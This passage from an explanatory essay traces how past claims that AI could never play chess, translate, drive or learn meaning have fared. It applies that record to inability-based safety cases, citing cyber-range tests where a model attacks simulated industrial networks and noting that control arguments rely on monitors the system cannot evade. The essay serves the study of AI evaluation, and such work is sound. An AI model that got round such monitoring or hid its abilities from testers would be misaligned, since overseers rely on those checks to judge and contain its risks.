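# How claims about what AI could never do have fared, and what their record means for safety cases based on inability

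## What are capability-ceiling claims and inability-based safety cases?

A capability-ceiling claim is a claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems built by a given method will never do a given task. Claims that machines would never do certain things were common by 1950. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus proposed limits on what the programs of his day could do, and experts now propose limits for large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Some developers now also argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous ability, such as the ability to break into a company's network without human help. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An inability argument is the part of a safety case arguing that the system could not cause a given harm even without safeguards.

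Both kinds of claim usually start from the observation that a machine failed a task. A ceiling claim covers machines that nobody has built yet and has no end date, whereas an inability argument only has to hold for one system, for as long as people can use it.

### Four statements about one task

The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), described how it lets AI models attack simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, attempted this range with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and did not complete it. Someone might draw any of four statements from that result, each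 stronger than the one before:

1. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower.
2. Claude Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower.
3. No large language model will ever complete Cooling Tower.
4. No machine can complete Cooling Tower.

The institute asserted only the failure. The other three are illustrations.

A record of the runs is enough to support the report of failure, provided it gives the model version, the budget and the date. The report that the model failed in April will remain true whatever happens later, but it is less informative than it looks. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the AI Security Institute warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking operational technology. Performance on the ranges was also still rising as the model neared its token limit.

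To say that the model *cannot* do the task is to say a good deal more. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, worked out what such sentences mean. They start from a definition that they think most practitioners already use. A model M is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions B (the prompt, the tools, the procedure for picking each next word) in which M does the task reliably. Written out with its negation, the definition gives:

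- M can do the task: for at least one B, M succeeds reliably.
- M cannot do the task: for every B, M does not succeed reliably.

One set-up in which an AI system succeeds at a task is enough to show that it can do the task. Failures, however many, don't show that it can't unless the tester also has a reason to think that the conditions were about as good as any could be. Finding those conditions is called elicitation.

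Harding and Sharadin also require that the model try to do the task. Their test procedure discards a run unless the best explanation of the model's output is that it was aiming at the task. On their account, a refusal is no evidence of inability, because a model that declines to attack a network has not tried to. They also let the required reliability vary with the task, because even one success may be worrying for some harmful abilities.

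A claim that a model "cannot" do something is also tied to a date, even if it doesn't state one. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By that convention, further training makes a new model, and a finding about the old one does not automatically apply to it. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The April report of failure remains true. The new result doesn't settle whether the April checkpoint could have succeeded under better conditions. But the claim "Claude Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower", with no version specified, would have been false within weeks.

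Those three successes also refute both of the stronger statements. The statement about large language models is a capability-ceiling claim, and supporting it would have required a reason why the method itself must fall short, even in models with more training and better tools than any yet tested. Failures of existing models can suggest such a reason but aren't enough without one.

A ceiling claim must also define what counts as the method, and that definition is easy to change. Harding and Sharadin would count a model with very complex scaffolding (software that chains the model's outputs together and connects them to tools) as a new model. A defender of a ceiling claim could similarly say that a language model with a code interpreter is no longer just a language model. The claim about every possible machine avoids this problem, but only a mathematical proof or a law of nature could support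 it. Neither the claim about a method nor the claim about every possible machine specifies a date.

Writers on AI still move between saying "never" and saying "not now". *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), a paper about assessing students, discusses Zahavy's argument that current models are structurally incapable of abduction, the step of forming a new hypothesis to explain the facts. The paper deliberately softens this claim, saying that abduction is what models are weakest at and that the boundary moves. The difference matters in practice because a teacher can build an exam on a structural limit and leave it unchanged, whereas an exam built on a current weakness offers "friction, not security".

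### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases come from engineering. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries with dangerous machinery followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case is distinctive because it argues for an outcome. Test results or a checklist of good practice are not enough on their own. The developer has to explain why the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable, and reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

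*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its case from claims (statements about the world), arguments and evidence. Claims near the top of a safety case tend to be vague, such as that the system cannot make cyberattackers more effective. Claims near the bottom are specific enough to check, such as that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a particular set of tasks.

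Arguments connect the levels. An argument by decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones that together cover it. An argument by substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, so that "the system is poor at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the system failed a suite of vulnerability-finding tasks". Evidence supports the checkable claims and may be test results, expert opinion, development logs or a proof. A careful author also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or unsupported.

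### Inability, control and trustworthiness

A developer can argue in several ways that a system will not do some harmful thing X. Goemans and colleagues define three of them:

- Inability: the system is not capable of X, even without any safeguards.
- Control: the system is not capable of X, given the safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: even if the system is capable of X, it will consistently behave well and so avoid X.

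For a model that might attack industrial networks, an inability argument is that the model would fail even if a criminal had sole access to it with every filter switched off. A control argument might be that, even if the model could succeed in those circumstances, monitoring software would detect the attack and stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would refuse even if it could succeed, whoever asked and however they asked.

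The categories come from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which also includes a fourth, deference, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. The paper sets a strict standard for inability. The system must be unable to cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power, and it must fail the test tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at those tasks. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mainly on inability at first and, as systems grew more powerful, on control and then trustworthiness.

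A control argument still depends on the system being unable to get around the safeguards. So the question of how to establish an inability remains even after models become skilled enough to cause harm.

### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that developers make an inability argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe, even if they never write the argument down. Testers choose proxy tasks to stand in for a dangerous activity, and treat failure on those tasks as inability to do the activity itself. Goemans and colleagues note that this assumes the tasks and test conditions represent the real world well enough. A ceiling claim that starts from failed tests needs the same inference from proxy tasks to the real activity, and must also generalize from the systems tested to every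 system the method could produce.

A model can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists chance variation in the output, ambiguous wording and faults in the software that reads the answers. It recommends looking for stable patterns across groups of similar tasks rather than drawing conclusions from a single failed item.

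That helps with chance errors, but much less with a fault in the testing conditions that affects every task alike. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may not manage it in a badly lit room. In that room, an examiner would learn no more about his skill from a hundred vases than from ten. Linguists and psychologists call the skill competence and its display performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies this distinction to AI testing, with the same warning that a system may fail a test despite having the competence.

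Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with another prompt, another tool or more training. They observe that safety cases nevertheless often assume that a model is unlikely to cause harm with an ability it does not show in tests.

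Safety engineers also object that AI safety cases tend to present a system as safe because the developer found nothing wrong at deployment. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with an aircraft engine, which is safe to use because its designers made particular decisions to make it so. The criticism is fair, but AI developers often have no such decisions to cite. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. This means there is usually no design decision that explains why a model cannot do something. When there is one, such as a change to the training process meant to limit knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, the argument can rest on more than the model's failure in tests.

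### "Never" and "not this system, now"

The problems so far affect ceiling claims and inability arguments alike, but inability arguments have the advantage of a narrower scope. Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to concern an individual system and to state the conditions under which it holds. Their illustrative sketch allows for one year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolding, plus a margin for additional training. Once those allowances are used up, the developer must write a new case. Clymer and colleagues tie the argument to a "deployment window", and extending the window requires reassessing the system.

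An inability claim limited to current systems and a short period is far easier to get right than a ceiling claim. Suppose an AI system does something fifteen years after a ceiling claim said AI never could. The ceiling claim was false from the start, but a one-year inability claim about the same task, renewed each January for the systems of the time, would have been right fourteen times and wrong once. A list of refuted ceiling claims therefore cannot by itself show that inability arguments are unreliable. But the year the inability claim is wrong is the year people could get hurt, and developers most need a safety case when their systems are close to gaining the ability in question. The AI Security Institute accepts that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a system needs stronger safeguards.

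The narrower scope also reduces the conditions that testers must consider. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, where the danger is misuse by people, testers need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out of the model, so "every B" becomes "every B that an attacker could find in the period". They do not accept this limit for a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that its testers never found.

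"This system" and "now" can both be hard to pin down. Companies often build products on a model that another firm maintains, and Lee and colleagues warn that the supplier may update it without notice, so that the safety case describes a system no longer in use. Goemans and colleagues observe that once a model is openly released and people can copy it freely, its developer cannot effectively take it offline. The deployment period then has no end, so an inability argument for such a model has to cover every tool, prompt and round of fine-tuning that anyone will ever apply to it, which brings it much nearer to a claim of "never".

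### Five outcomes for an old claim

Scoring a ceiling claim fairly requires holding it to its original wording and scope. Five outcomes are possible. The claims in the last column are invented examples.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted within its own scope | A system built by the method in question did the task. | "No large language model will ever complete Cooling Tower", judged after May 2026. |
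| Overtaken by a different method | A machine did the task, but by a method that the claim did not cover. | "No program of hand-written rules will ever complete Cooling Tower", if only language models have done so. |
| Still standing | The task is clear, people have seriously tried it with machines, and none has succeeded. | "No large language model will ever complete Cooling Tower", judged in April 2026. |
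| Undecided | The claim is testable, but the evidence does not settle it. | "No large language model can attack a well-defended network on its own", judged in April 2026, when the AI Security Institute had only ranges without active defenders. |
| Untestable | No observation would count against the claim. | "No machine will ever truly understand the network it attacks." |

The distinction between refuted and overtaken claims matters because it shows who was wrong. The person who made an overtaken claim may have been right about the method, but anyone who took it to mean that machines could never do the task was wrong. A safety planner would usually have made that mistake. The grade "still standing" is provisional, because a single success could refute a "never" at any time and, without a proof, no number of failures can confirm it.

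## What became of the ceilings claimed before deep learning?

In December 1965 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, circulated *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in which Dreyfus (1965) argued that people process information in three ways that no digital computer can copy. One was fringe consciousness, a background awareness of many things at once, such as a chess player's sense of the whole board before focusing on part of it. Another was the ability to tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. The third was ambiguity tolerance, the ability to leave a word or a situation only as precise as the task requires. Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas by whether they depend on these abilities.

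| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His verdict for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: people learn it by repetition, and meaning and context don't matter | Memory games, mazes solved by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Non-formal: it depends on meaning and context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognizing varied and distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" |
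| Simple formal: all meanings are explicit, and the possibilities are few enough to calculate | Nim, checkers, proofs in branches of mathematics where a mechanical procedure settles every question, reading a typed page | Programmable |
| Complex formal: the rules are explicit, but there are too many possibilities to list | Chess, Go, proofs in branches of mathematics with no such procedure, finding complex patterns in noise | Amenable "to only a small extent" |

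Dreyfus limited these verdicts to digital computers. He wrote that significant progress on non-formal and complex formal activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain. But his claim had no end date, and it covered any program that anyone might write for a digital computer.

### Chess

Dreyfus argued that chess programmers who kept refining their definitions would run into limits that were "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". To judge a position, a program needs definitions of terms such as "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether capturing it would reveal a check, who is ahead and who is attacking, and some of those factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program plays crudely if the programmer cuts the definition short, but loops without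 ever moving if it has to follow every dependency. In Dreyfus's account, a human player avoids the problem by making "danger" only as precise as the next move requires. He admitted that he could not tell how complete the definitions had to be for good chess, or even for mediocre chess.

The sentence people remember, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", comes from an earlier part of the paper, where Dreyfus surveyed the programs that existed in 1965. He was responding to Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. His assessment was about right. A program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, although Dreyfus also quoted a description of two games by an IBM program that called its play "passable amateur".

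In 1965 Dreyfus reported that a child had beaten a chess program. Retellings have turned this report into a claim about what computers could never do. CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, a history written for a group of anthropologists who study technology, says he believed that a computer could not beat a human, "even a child".

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began writing the chess program Mac Hack in November 1966. In January 1967 it entered a tournament in Boston, where it lost four games and drew one. According to CASTAC, that earned it a rating of around 1200, the level of a strong social player, and it eventually reached a performance rating of 1820, inside the US Chess Federation's Class A. Dreyfus accepted an invitation to play the program in 1967 and lost. Greenblatt recalled that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player.

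Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who soon afterwards wrote *Perceptrons* with Marvin Minsky, a book on the limits of simple neural networks, arranged the game. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) describes the dispute that followed. A computing newsletter reprinted the moves with the "no chess program" sentence as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that the newsletter had misquoted him, because he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Papert replied that "no program can" could mean either that no existing program does it or that no program possibly could. Dreyfus had also written that digital computers "cannot" exhibit intelligent behavior, and Papert asked whether Dreyfus would say that this too had been true when he wrote it if a computer did so tomorrow.

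Dreyfus was right about the sentence, but Papert was right that the paper used the weakness of existing programs as evidence about all future ones. Papert also pointed out that Mac Hack's creditable tournament chess was a problem for Dreyfus whether or not it was a significant development. If it was not, the supposed boundary lay beyond what most people can do, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. If it was, Dreyfus's method of locating the boundary had already failed.

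In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its designers had largely written and tuned by hand. Deep Blue used a cut-off definition of danger, which Dreyfus thought would produce crude play, but it made up for this by looking much further ahead. Papert had noticed in 1968 that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. He complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation had room for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

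Dreyfus's claim about chess counts as refuted within its own scope. The winner was a digital computer running a much faster version of the sort of program he had criticized. "To only a small extent" is vague, but no reasonable reading of it covers beating the world champion.

Mortimer Taube's claim about chess seems at first to have fared even worse. Taube had a doctorate in philosophy, had invented a method of indexing documents and ran a company that handled technical information. In 1960 he wrote in a letter that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". Many years later an online list of scientists' unfounded pessimism included the sentence, with a note that computers soon began to beat amateurs and then experts.

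A critic of the list went back to the letter and found that Taube had been writing about what a player sees, not saying that machines would choose bad moves. A person sees at a glance that the line between two pieces is empty. Taube accepted that a digital machine could work this out, but he denied that the calculation was the same as seeing it. He wrote that much of the enjoyment of chess came from this spatial side of the game, and so a machine could not play it in the usual sense of the word. The list's compiler added a note conceding that the example seemed wrong.

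Deep Blue's victory is therefore no evidence against Taube. The same critic made a better objection, which is that people blind from birth can learn chess, and nobody doubts that they are playing it. This was as good a reason to reject Taube's definition of playing in 1960 as it is now. Unless somebody finds a way to test what a machine experiences, the claim counts as untestable. Because no chess result could refute it, it was also useless to anyone in 1960 who wanted to know how well machines would eventually play.

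### Translation

Dreyfus was harsher about non-formal activity than about chess, and one of his main examples was translation. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years, and he called the results an unequivocal failure. He drew on the work of the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first academic to work full-time on machine translation.

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his case on the sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where a little boy finally finds his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator usually has to choose between two different words. Any reader chooses the enclosure without hesitation, because a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable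 program" would enable an electronic computer to make that choice.

Many of Bar-Hillel's colleagues expected context to settle the meaning of ambiguous words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start machine translation research, had suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. He gave the examples "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". The first pen is a writing tool and the second is an enclosure, but both sentences contain the same words, so a program that checks only which words occur together will translate "pen" the same way in each.

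Bar-Hillel said that giving the machine the missing knowledge would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because the facts that people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same. Macklovitch (1995) later made the same point, that the pen sentence requires the ability to reason about sizes as well as knowledge of them.

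Bar-Hillel alternated between two claims of very different strength. In some places he wrote only that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not come in the "foreseeable future". In others he wrote that no program for it was even imaginable, and that a few percent of the work would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". Yet he had earlier described roughly what such a program would need. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that full automation would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that improve by learning, or some combination of the two. Large language models combine them. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 3.2 trillion bits, and it learns the values of those parameters from text, so nobody has to compile the encyclopedia.

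The claim about the foreseeable future held up for a long time. Masterman (1959), replying to an early version of the pen argument, defended the feasibility of fully automatic translation that was only "reasonably idiomatic". The difficulty remained some sixty years later. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested neural translation systems from around 2020 on 1,200 Chinese sentences with ambiguities that take common sense to resolve. Each sentence came with a correct and an incorrect English translation, and the systems scored 60.1% at best, where guessing would have scored 50%.

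The stronger claim has failed. Bar-Hillel's standard was the work of a qualified human translator, and he later explained that he meant an average one, mistakes included. WMT, an annual machine translation competition, allows a comparison because its expert annotators mark errors in a human translation as well as in the machines' output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the results. In 2022 and 2023 the human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 the best machine outscored it in all three pairs tested (English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese).

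Over the three years, between 19% and 87% of segments in the human translations contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. So the 2024 results don't show that machines have overtaken the best human translators, but Bar-Hillel's standard was lower than that.

Machines still mistranslate sentences very like his. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that most leading models get wrong. One of them is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has separate words for male and female nurses, and the masculine one is correct here because the nurses hold a men's record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose the feminine word. On the evaluation set, the best model passed between 37% and 44% of the examples, depending on which model did the marking.

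Those scores are weak evidence about ordinary translation, because contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed it. They also don't establish an inability. When Zouhar and colleagues put the marking rules in the prompt, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some of the rules practically give away the answer, which explains part of the rise. But the rise still suggests that the models mainly have trouble detecting the trap, and can usually produce a correct translation once they detect it.

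The pen sentence is no longer a fair test, because it has been in print with its solution for 66 years and language models train on text of that kind. Fresh sentences and overall quality are better evidence, and they count against the claim that no program could match a human translator. That claim covers neural networks, which are programs running on electronic computers, so it is refuted for at least the three language pairs of 2024. Dreyfus's "totally intractable" claim is refuted too.

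### Go and city traffic

Dreyfus had put Go in the same area as chess, but for a long time Go seemed more likely to stay beyond computers. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years, or even longer, to beat humans at Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so searching ahead becomes impractical after far fewer moves. No one knew how to write rules that judged a Go position well, either.

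In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It still searched ahead, but it used neural networks to select which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. The networks had learned from records of human games and from games the program played against itself. Machines have stayed ahead of human professionals since then.

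Hut made a hedged forecast, not a ceiling claim, so it doesn't belong under any of the outcomes for claims of "never". The forecast was off by about eighty years. The difficulties were real for the programs of 1997, but they were no guide to how soon somebody would find a different kind of program.

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane were similarly careful in *The New Division of Labor* (2004), a book about which jobs computers would take over. They described a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who has to handle a constant stream of sights and sounds, and wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce the driver's behavior. This was a doubt about finding rules, but people now often cite it as a claim that computers would never drive.

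In 2004 it was reasonable to doubt that a computer could turn left across traffic. In March of that year DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the desert, with no traffic, and the best entrant covered less than eight miles of the roughly 140-mile course. By October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was offering the public rides in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. The service has since expanded to other cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, where its cars routinely turn left across traffic.

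Waymo's cars rely on neural networks trained on large amounts of driving data to recognize and predict what other road users do. This method made Levy and Murnane's claim obsolete without anyone discovering their set of rules.

### Was Dreyfus right about rules and wrong about computers?

Dreyfus's defenders often say that he was right about hand-written rules and wrong only about digital computers. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) came close to this view. It called his predictions "astoundingly prescient", especially for an outsider. It credited him with seeing how much trouble ambiguity and context would give programmers, and with spotting a cycle of early success, grand promises and disappointment. It faulted him for taking the limits he claimed to extremes and for failing to foresee that researchers would develop new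 methods. Dreyfus later said that he had never called AI's achievements impossible, but Armstrong and his co-authors discounted this because his 1965 paper strongly suggests a bound on progress.

Their verdict fits translation well. Driving, which Dreyfus did not discuss in that paper, followed much the same course. The verdict fits chess less well, because hand-written rules were enough there once computers were fast enough. Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with predicting that decent chess computers were "still a long way off", but Mac Hack entered its first tournament thirteen months after his paper. So he also underestimated hand-written rules, at least where speed could make up for their crudeness.

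Dreyfus's claim about computers covers neural networks run on digital chips. He asked whether even an approximate analysis of intelligent behavior into discrete, determinate operations was probable, and answered no. A neural network on a digital chip consists entirely of such operations. This rules out a more generous reading that would save the claim too, in which neural networks are the different sort of computer Dreyfus was waiting for and engineers happen to simulate them on digital chips. That reading has some basis, because Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered whether engineers could design a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network.

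By 1968, Papert had pointed out Dreyfus's mistake of concluding that a problem had no solution because one algorithm had failed. Bar-Hillel made the same mistake when he argued that no machine could have the knowledge in an encyclopedia because no one could write such an encyclopedia for it. Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel had good reasons to think that programmers could not write down what a translator knows, but they gave no good reason why a machine could not learn it.

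## What became of the ceilings claimed for deep learning?

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, gave machines a way to learn what Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel thought nobody could write down. Its critics therefore accepted that machines learn, but argued that the training data or the training method leaves out something essential. Most of their claims concern language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. Some critics said that these models could never do a particular thing, while others reported only that a model had failed, and readers took the failure for a permanent limit.

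### Meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) worded its claim about natural language understanding (NLU) more carefully than most. It defines form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers use expressions to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. The paper uses "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings of symbols. Because the training data contains expressions but no intents, it concludes that such a system has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it gets.

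They illustrated this with a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, each with one stranded English speaker. The octopus learns to predict the replies so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer because it has never connected the word "stick" with any stick. GPT-2, a 2019 model from the US company OpenAI, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

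The sensible advice that today's chatbots give about bears doesn't refute the claim, because companies also train them on people's ratings of their answers, on pictures and on problems with checkable solutions. Bender and Koller had accepted that data of this sort might supply some meaning. They also conceded that ordinary text can contain more than form, since the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. The strict version of the claim applies only to systems trained on form alone, which few people now use.

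But anyone who read the paper as a forecast of what language models would do was badly misled. Bender and Koller thought it "patently unfair" to ask a model trained only on Java code to execute a program. Four years later, in *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict the output of 800 short Python functions. GPT-4 got 81% right when it worked step by step. It had learned from far more than bare code, so this result too is outside the claim's scope.

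One of the paper's supporting arguments has also weakened. Bender and Koller wrote that to keep up a conversation without learning meaning, the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello, then retrained it with a quarter of the possible games missing. Tested on games from the full range, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which it couldn't have done by looking up memorized positions. A system that sees only strings can evidently learn the rules that generate them, which is something between memorizing and understanding. Othello moves are still only form by Bender and Koller's definition, so the experiment doesn't refute their conclusion.

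Bender and Koller's claim about meaning is closer to untestable than to refuted, because it's hard to say what result would overturn it. They wrote that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if translation systems that learn from separate text in two languages, with no translated examples, ever matched ordinary ones. But they added that such a result might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They also predicted that a system trained on form alone would fail a "sufficiently sensitive test", but a defender of the claim can always say that a test the system passes isn't sensitive enough.

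### Objects on tables

In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave the example of an object on a table. Everybody knows that if you push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, and said that a machine trained on text, even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", was "never gonna learn about this".

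LeCun made a proper ceiling claim, that a specific method would never manage a specific task, and it lasted about ten months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its first model, GPT-3.5, took in only text, and it answered LeCun's question correctly when people tried it. OpenAI dated the model's training data to 2021, before the interview, so the model probably didn't get the answer from LeCun.

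*A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023) records a similar exchange about a vase in the middle of a round table one meter across. ChatGPT answered that pushing the vase 51 centimeters in any direction would send it off the edge, and that a metal vase might only be dented. West (2023) found in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* that GPT-4 scored far above GPT-3.5 on the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of whether students understand Newton's laws. However, xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) reported that it was still easy to get GPT-4 to say outrageous things about everyday items.

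LeCun may have been right that no text stated his fact, but people often write about cups on trays, passengers on ships and luggage on carts, and a learner can infer the general rule from those descriptions. Like Bar-Hillel, he didn't allow for a machine that could work out unstated facts.

By 2024 LeCun had put numbers to the argument. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* he estimated that a large model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with the optic nerve carrying about 20 megabytes a second:

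16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

So the child has taken in about fifty times as much data. Fridman objected that language is already compressed and carries more information per byte. LeCun agreed, but answered that compressed data is less redundant and therefore harder to learn from in this way. The calculation shows that the child has more raw data, but not which facts are missing from the text, and the table example shows why guessing at them is risky.

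LeCun also narrowed the claim in that interview, making it much easier to defend than the one about GPT-5000. He limited it to "the type of LLMs that we are working with today" (large language models). He said a model could plan a trip from New York to Paris, down to the level of detail that words can express, if somebody trained it to, but could not plan the muscle movements for getting out of a chair.

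He has not softened his tone, though. Brown University (2026) reported that he told an audience in April that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". This is hard to reconcile with *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), in which the model steered a robot using one still camera frame per action. When the robot's forward motion took an object out of view, GPT-5.1 correctly inferred where the object should now be. The study was short and used a single model. GPT-5.1 also learned from images, so its success is evidence against "completely helpless" but doesn't show what text alone can teach.

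The psychologist Gary Marcus had made a related argument about GPT-2. He published simple prompts that it got wrong, such as one asking how many trophies were on a table after someone added another, and concluded that language models needed something besides more text. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* later repeated the prompts word for word on an advanced version of GPT-3, with a similar new example for each to check that OpenAI hadn't patched in Marcus's answers. That version avoided most of the mistakes, on the new examples too.

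Marcus, in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, replied that "lots of individual mistakes have been addressed", but that the models still got easy word problems wrong because they lacked "world models", internal representations of how things unfold over time. He added that LeCun, who used to accuse him of fighting a rearguard battle, was now making the same points. Marcus can fairly say that fixing particular mistakes doesn't prove that a world model exists, but if the mistakes can disappear while the supposed defect remains, they were poor evidence for it.

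### Two failures that came from the test

In English, one clause can sit inside another. After "The keys that the man near the cabinet", the next verb has to be singular, as in "holds", because it belongs to the man. The plural verb for the keys comes later. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four language models on choices of this kind. All four were transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The models were almost perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together, but did worse than chance when three more words, such as "near the cabinet", separated them. Lakretz and colleagues took this as a shortcoming in how transformers process structure, which many linguists regard as a hallmark ability of human language.

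Andrew Lampinen (2022), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, noticed that the people in the comparison had received instructions and practice, while the models had not. He gave larger models of the same general type a short prompt with a few examples, which was much less than the people's training. The models then outperformed the people, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. He also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences before they had practiced.

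Something similar happened recently with vision. *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (2026) showed eight models pictures of 19 objects and asked which action a robot should perform on each. "Push" was correct for eight of the objects, but the models chose it only once in 64 attempts at those eight. None of them scored as well overall as a program that always answered "pull". Their answers were about how to pick the object up, which is a reasonable thing for a robot to do with an object such as a camera, even though the scores made them look unable to represent pushing at all. When the question named the part, such as a button, GPT-5 got all eight right and its overall accuracy rose from 47% to 95%.

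Neither reversal depended on a new kind of machine. The second didn't even require a new model.

### Puzzles

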